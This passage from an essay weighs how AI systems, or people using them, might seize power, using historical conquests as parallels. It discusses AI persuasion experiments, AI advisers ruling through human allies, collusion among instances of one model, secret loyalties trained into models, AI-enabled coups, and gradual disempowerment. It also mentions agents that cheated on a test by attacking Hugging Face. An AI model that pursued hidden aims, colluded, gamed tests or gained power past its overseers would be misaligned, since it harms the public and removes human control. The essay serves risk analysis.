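| Time for output to double | Lead with a delay of four months | Lead with a delay of eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 per cent a year) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |
| 6 months | 1.59 times | 2.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
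| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

If AI greatly accelerated growth, a delay that seems harmless now could leave rivals far behind, even if it stayed the same length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this kind of lead, in which the leader is further along the same growth curve as everyone else. It also describes how a country or company at the technological frontier might make a temporary lead permanent, for example by taking sources of power that nobody has used yet, filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or shaping regulation in its own favour.

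Even a 1.26-fold lead in output could matter in a war. If military forces grew in proportion to output, and Lanchester's square law applied, the leader would have 1.59 times its rival's fighting strength and could destroy the rival while keeping 61 per cent of its own forces. But two such rivals fighting together would have two and a half times the leader's fighting strength, so the outcome would depend on alliances, as it did in Mexico.

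Epoch's delay only approximates the lead this calculation needs. It may be too short because it compares published models, and a company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. A rival that downloads a model also needs chips to run it, just as a tribe with muskets needed gunpowder, and developers who now give their models away could stop. The delay may also be too long, because the leader's closest rivals are usually other companies with closed models, which may be less than four months behind.

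Few researchers expect one AI to face only unaided humans. Collier notes that even *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and dangerous progress, describes several AIs competing and becoming more capable over years. Grace adds that people will have tools too. An AI that makes pictures is much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who uses picture-making software. One reader replied that two AIs should beat a person working with an AI, because the person would slow things down. That seems likely for fast work, but less so for rare, important decisions that leave time to consult a tool. Kokotajlo thinks a takeover would still be possible in a world full of AI that people mostly control, if one system were better than the rest, "but not that much better".

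### Advisers, allies and persuasion

The conquests suggest that such an AI would need allies. It could exploit the rivalries among governments, companies and political parties, each of which would like better advice than its competitors get. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI advisers to one human faction end up ruling by using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. He thinks this might require no new physical technology, only better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and spreading propaganda. He also said that an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military.

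Advisers and protectors have sometimes become rulers. The East India Company gained control over Indian princes through subsidiary alliances. Spain also ruled Mexico through local nobles at first and kept the existing system of tribute, as noted in a reply to Kokotajlo. An AI might likewise leave presidents and generals in place and govern through them.

The Company had its own troops, so a prince who changed his mind risked a war. A president who stops trusting an AI adviser can switch it off or ask a different one, unless the adviser already controls something the president can't do without. A government that let one AI system run its weapons, communications and payments would be much closer to the position of those princes than a government that only asked for advice.

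*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI can win people over. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinion by about 8 points and AI by about 13. After accounting for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than AI.

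The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their own conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its advantage disappeared. Normally it wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. This let it make far more factual claims, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. So the AI seems to have won by writing more rather than by finding better arguments, an advantage more like an army's numbers than a genius's insight.

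In the last experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by 21. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The result is weak evidence against that prediction, since the donors gave up real money, but giving away pennies to help children is very different from helping an AI take control of one's country.

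AI's effect on opinions also faded, from about 13 points to 2 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. There was no detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. Tlaxcala stayed with Cortés for almost two years, even through a severe defeat, because it expected to gain from the alliance. A fourteen-minute conversation doesn't create that kind of commitment, but an AI that people talk to and depend on every day might.

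Persuasive AI may give its owners more power than it gains itself. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to whoever can afford the best systems. Even if everyone could use them, developers might gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

### Common purpose

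A takeover by AI systems requires that enough of them work towards it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that hundreds of instances can cooperate without permission, but they were trying to cheat on a test. Grace doubts that most AI systems will have goals that make a takeover worthwhile. She gives the example of her own wish for romance, which ruling the universe might help her fulfil, but only in an absurdly inefficient way. Many AI systems may also have limited or short-term goals. A system that tries to increase Amazon's sales could sell people far too much and still have no reason to kill them.

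Grace also points out that the total amount of mental work matters, as does the share that goes into seeking power. Suppose AI does half of the world's mental work, a tenth of AI's work involves pursuing long-term goals, and a tenth of that long-term work goes towards gaining power for AI. This power-seeking then takes up only 0.5 per cent of all mental work, and people and other AI systems could use some of the rest to watch for it.

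This calculation treats AI systems as varying independently, like people, but instances of one model share their training. If training gave a widely used model a hidden aim, millions of instances might have it, and the last fraction could jump from nearly zero to nearly one when companies installed an update. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers won't be able to steer any of these systems well, so different AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Kraus answers that alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) may not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. A conspiracy would be risky if even a few members might report it.

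Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could take over while competing fiercely with one another, because the conquistadors did. The comparison is limited, however, because AI systems built by rival companies may have no shared loyalty like the conquistadors' loyalty to Spain. Although Cortés and Narváez fought over who would rule Mexico, both wanted Spain to have it, and Narváez's surviving men could join Cortés because they had nearly everything in common with him.

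Rivalry between AIs could also lead to an earlier takeover attempt. An online post, *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, describes AI factions that each grow stronger by waiting but risk another faction striking first. A faction that could count on human allies might move early to secure important resources. An AI that moved too early would be more likely to fail, which would probably be safer for people, but a failed attempt could still do great damage.

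### What people grant and what they can withhold

Grace's strongest argument is that people may not grant AI systems pay, property or votes. Companies would sell the systems' intellectual work and keep the money, so an AI could make its owner very rich while gaining almost nothing for itself, much as Trevithick's engines did more for Britain than for him. Grace thinks employers will also prefer people for some jobs because they can't be sure what an AI's goals are. But she concedes that if AI systems are very persuasive, some people may willingly hand them power, for example because they have come to believe that AIs are an oppressed minority.

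Narayanan and Kapoor generalise this into a policy. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people can let capability increase while limiting power through oversight, security and restrictions on what each system may do. They therefore think it is a mistake to assume that a sufficiently capable system would inevitably gain control. The history of gifted individuals supports them, since most clever people never gain power over others.

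But the attack on Hugging Face shows that such limits can fail. An AI that is skilled at hacking can gain power directly, without anyone's consent. Companies also have good reason to give AI more access, because an agent that must ask before every step is slow and expensive. Limits on power can work, but people have to keep accepting the delay and expense, and each company will worry about rivals that don't.

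Grace also tests the usual argument for AI takeover by replacing "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, they can do things no individual could, and many seek power. Yet people do not generally expect them to end humanity. She concludes that the argument proves too much unless its supporters can explain what makes AI different.

Soares replied that humans can't be stacked into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, those corporations would need good values put into them too. He is right about some tasks, because a committee can't always combine many ordinary insights into one brilliant one. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. But corporations already far surpass individuals at work that people can divide up. No single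 person could design and build a modern airliner, so Soares's answer explains only part of the difference.

Corporations are also more dangerous than Grace's comparison suggests, since the East India Company ended up governing much of India. As Grace mentions, corporations consist of people, and this usually restrains them. Employees can resign, strike, refuse an illegal order or tell a newspaper about it. A corporation whose staff were all instances of one AI model might have none of these restraints.

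### People who use AI to seize power

The same restraints apply to governments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, but his power depended on the obedience of the armed forces, and he could do little once they turned against him. The paper suggests that a sufficiently autonomous AI might one day organise such a coup remotely. The AI would have to win over many officers, though, and any of them could refuse or expose the plan.

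In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a few people could seize power using AI that obeys them, which would avoid much of this difficulty. Traditional coups require many human conspirators, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that AI could do the work of most of them. It describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begin to use it for their own ends. A head of government might be able to seize power even more easily. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a dictator could build a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots that would put down any uprising.

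Davidson and his co-authors also warn of secret loyalties. A developer might train a model to appear to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing a small group's interests, as a human spy might. Because companies can derive an entire AI workforce from a few systems, one act of tampering could spread to all of it, whereas a human plotter would have to recruit each official separately.

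This outcome meets more of the historical conditions than a takeover by AI alone. The plotters would start with a country or company, which would give them buildings, money, suppliers and some legal authority. They would need a technological lead only for long enough to capture a government, not a permanent lead over the world. Clive's plot at Plassey is a fairly close parallel, because he needed the support of a few of the nawab's commanders, not of all Bengal. An automated army would remove even the need to win over a commander like Mir Jafar.

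Such plots could fail for several reasons. Most armed forces do not yet have enough robots to do without soldiers, and company executives have no army. Colleagues might discover a model's secret loyalty by testing it, although nobody knows how reliably they could do so. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as an honourable officer would, but this would conflict with making AI completely obedient, which is one proposed way to prevent AI from taking power for itself.

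### Firms that replace workers

Patel expects automated firms rather than a coup or a rebellion, and such firms meet the historical conditions most easily. A firm doesn't need to hide from the authorities, because selling better products is legal, and customers and investors are willing allies. It also doesn't need a lead that rivals can never copy, because if every firm automates, workers lose their jobs whichever firm wins. Marginal Revolution quotes Patel's reasons for expecting such firms to improve quickly, including that they could distil what one AI has learned into another and keep the versions that work best.

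Grace's argument about ownership is a good reply to the idea that automated firms would put AI in charge. If the firms' profits go to shareholders, the shareholders gain power, and governments can tax them and redistribute the money. People might then become richer while working less. Automated firms may also spread more slowly than Patel's argument suggests, because large increases in how much code programmers write have so far produced much smaller increases in finished software.

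Even so, ownership may not protect most people's influence, because most people have much more to offer as workers than as shareholders. Governments have had to listen to them partly because they pay taxes, serve in armies and can stop work. The East India Company depended on Indian taxpayers and soldiers even while it ruled them, and the soldiers could mutiny. If AI firms paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. This kind of loss is commonly called gradual disempowerment, as in the title of *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026).

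Shareholders could also lose control of companies they still own. A board that relied on AI to run the company, write its reports and check its accounts would be unable to judge what the company was doing. The board could still vote to dismiss the AI managers, but if every competitor used similar ones, it might have nobody to replace them with.
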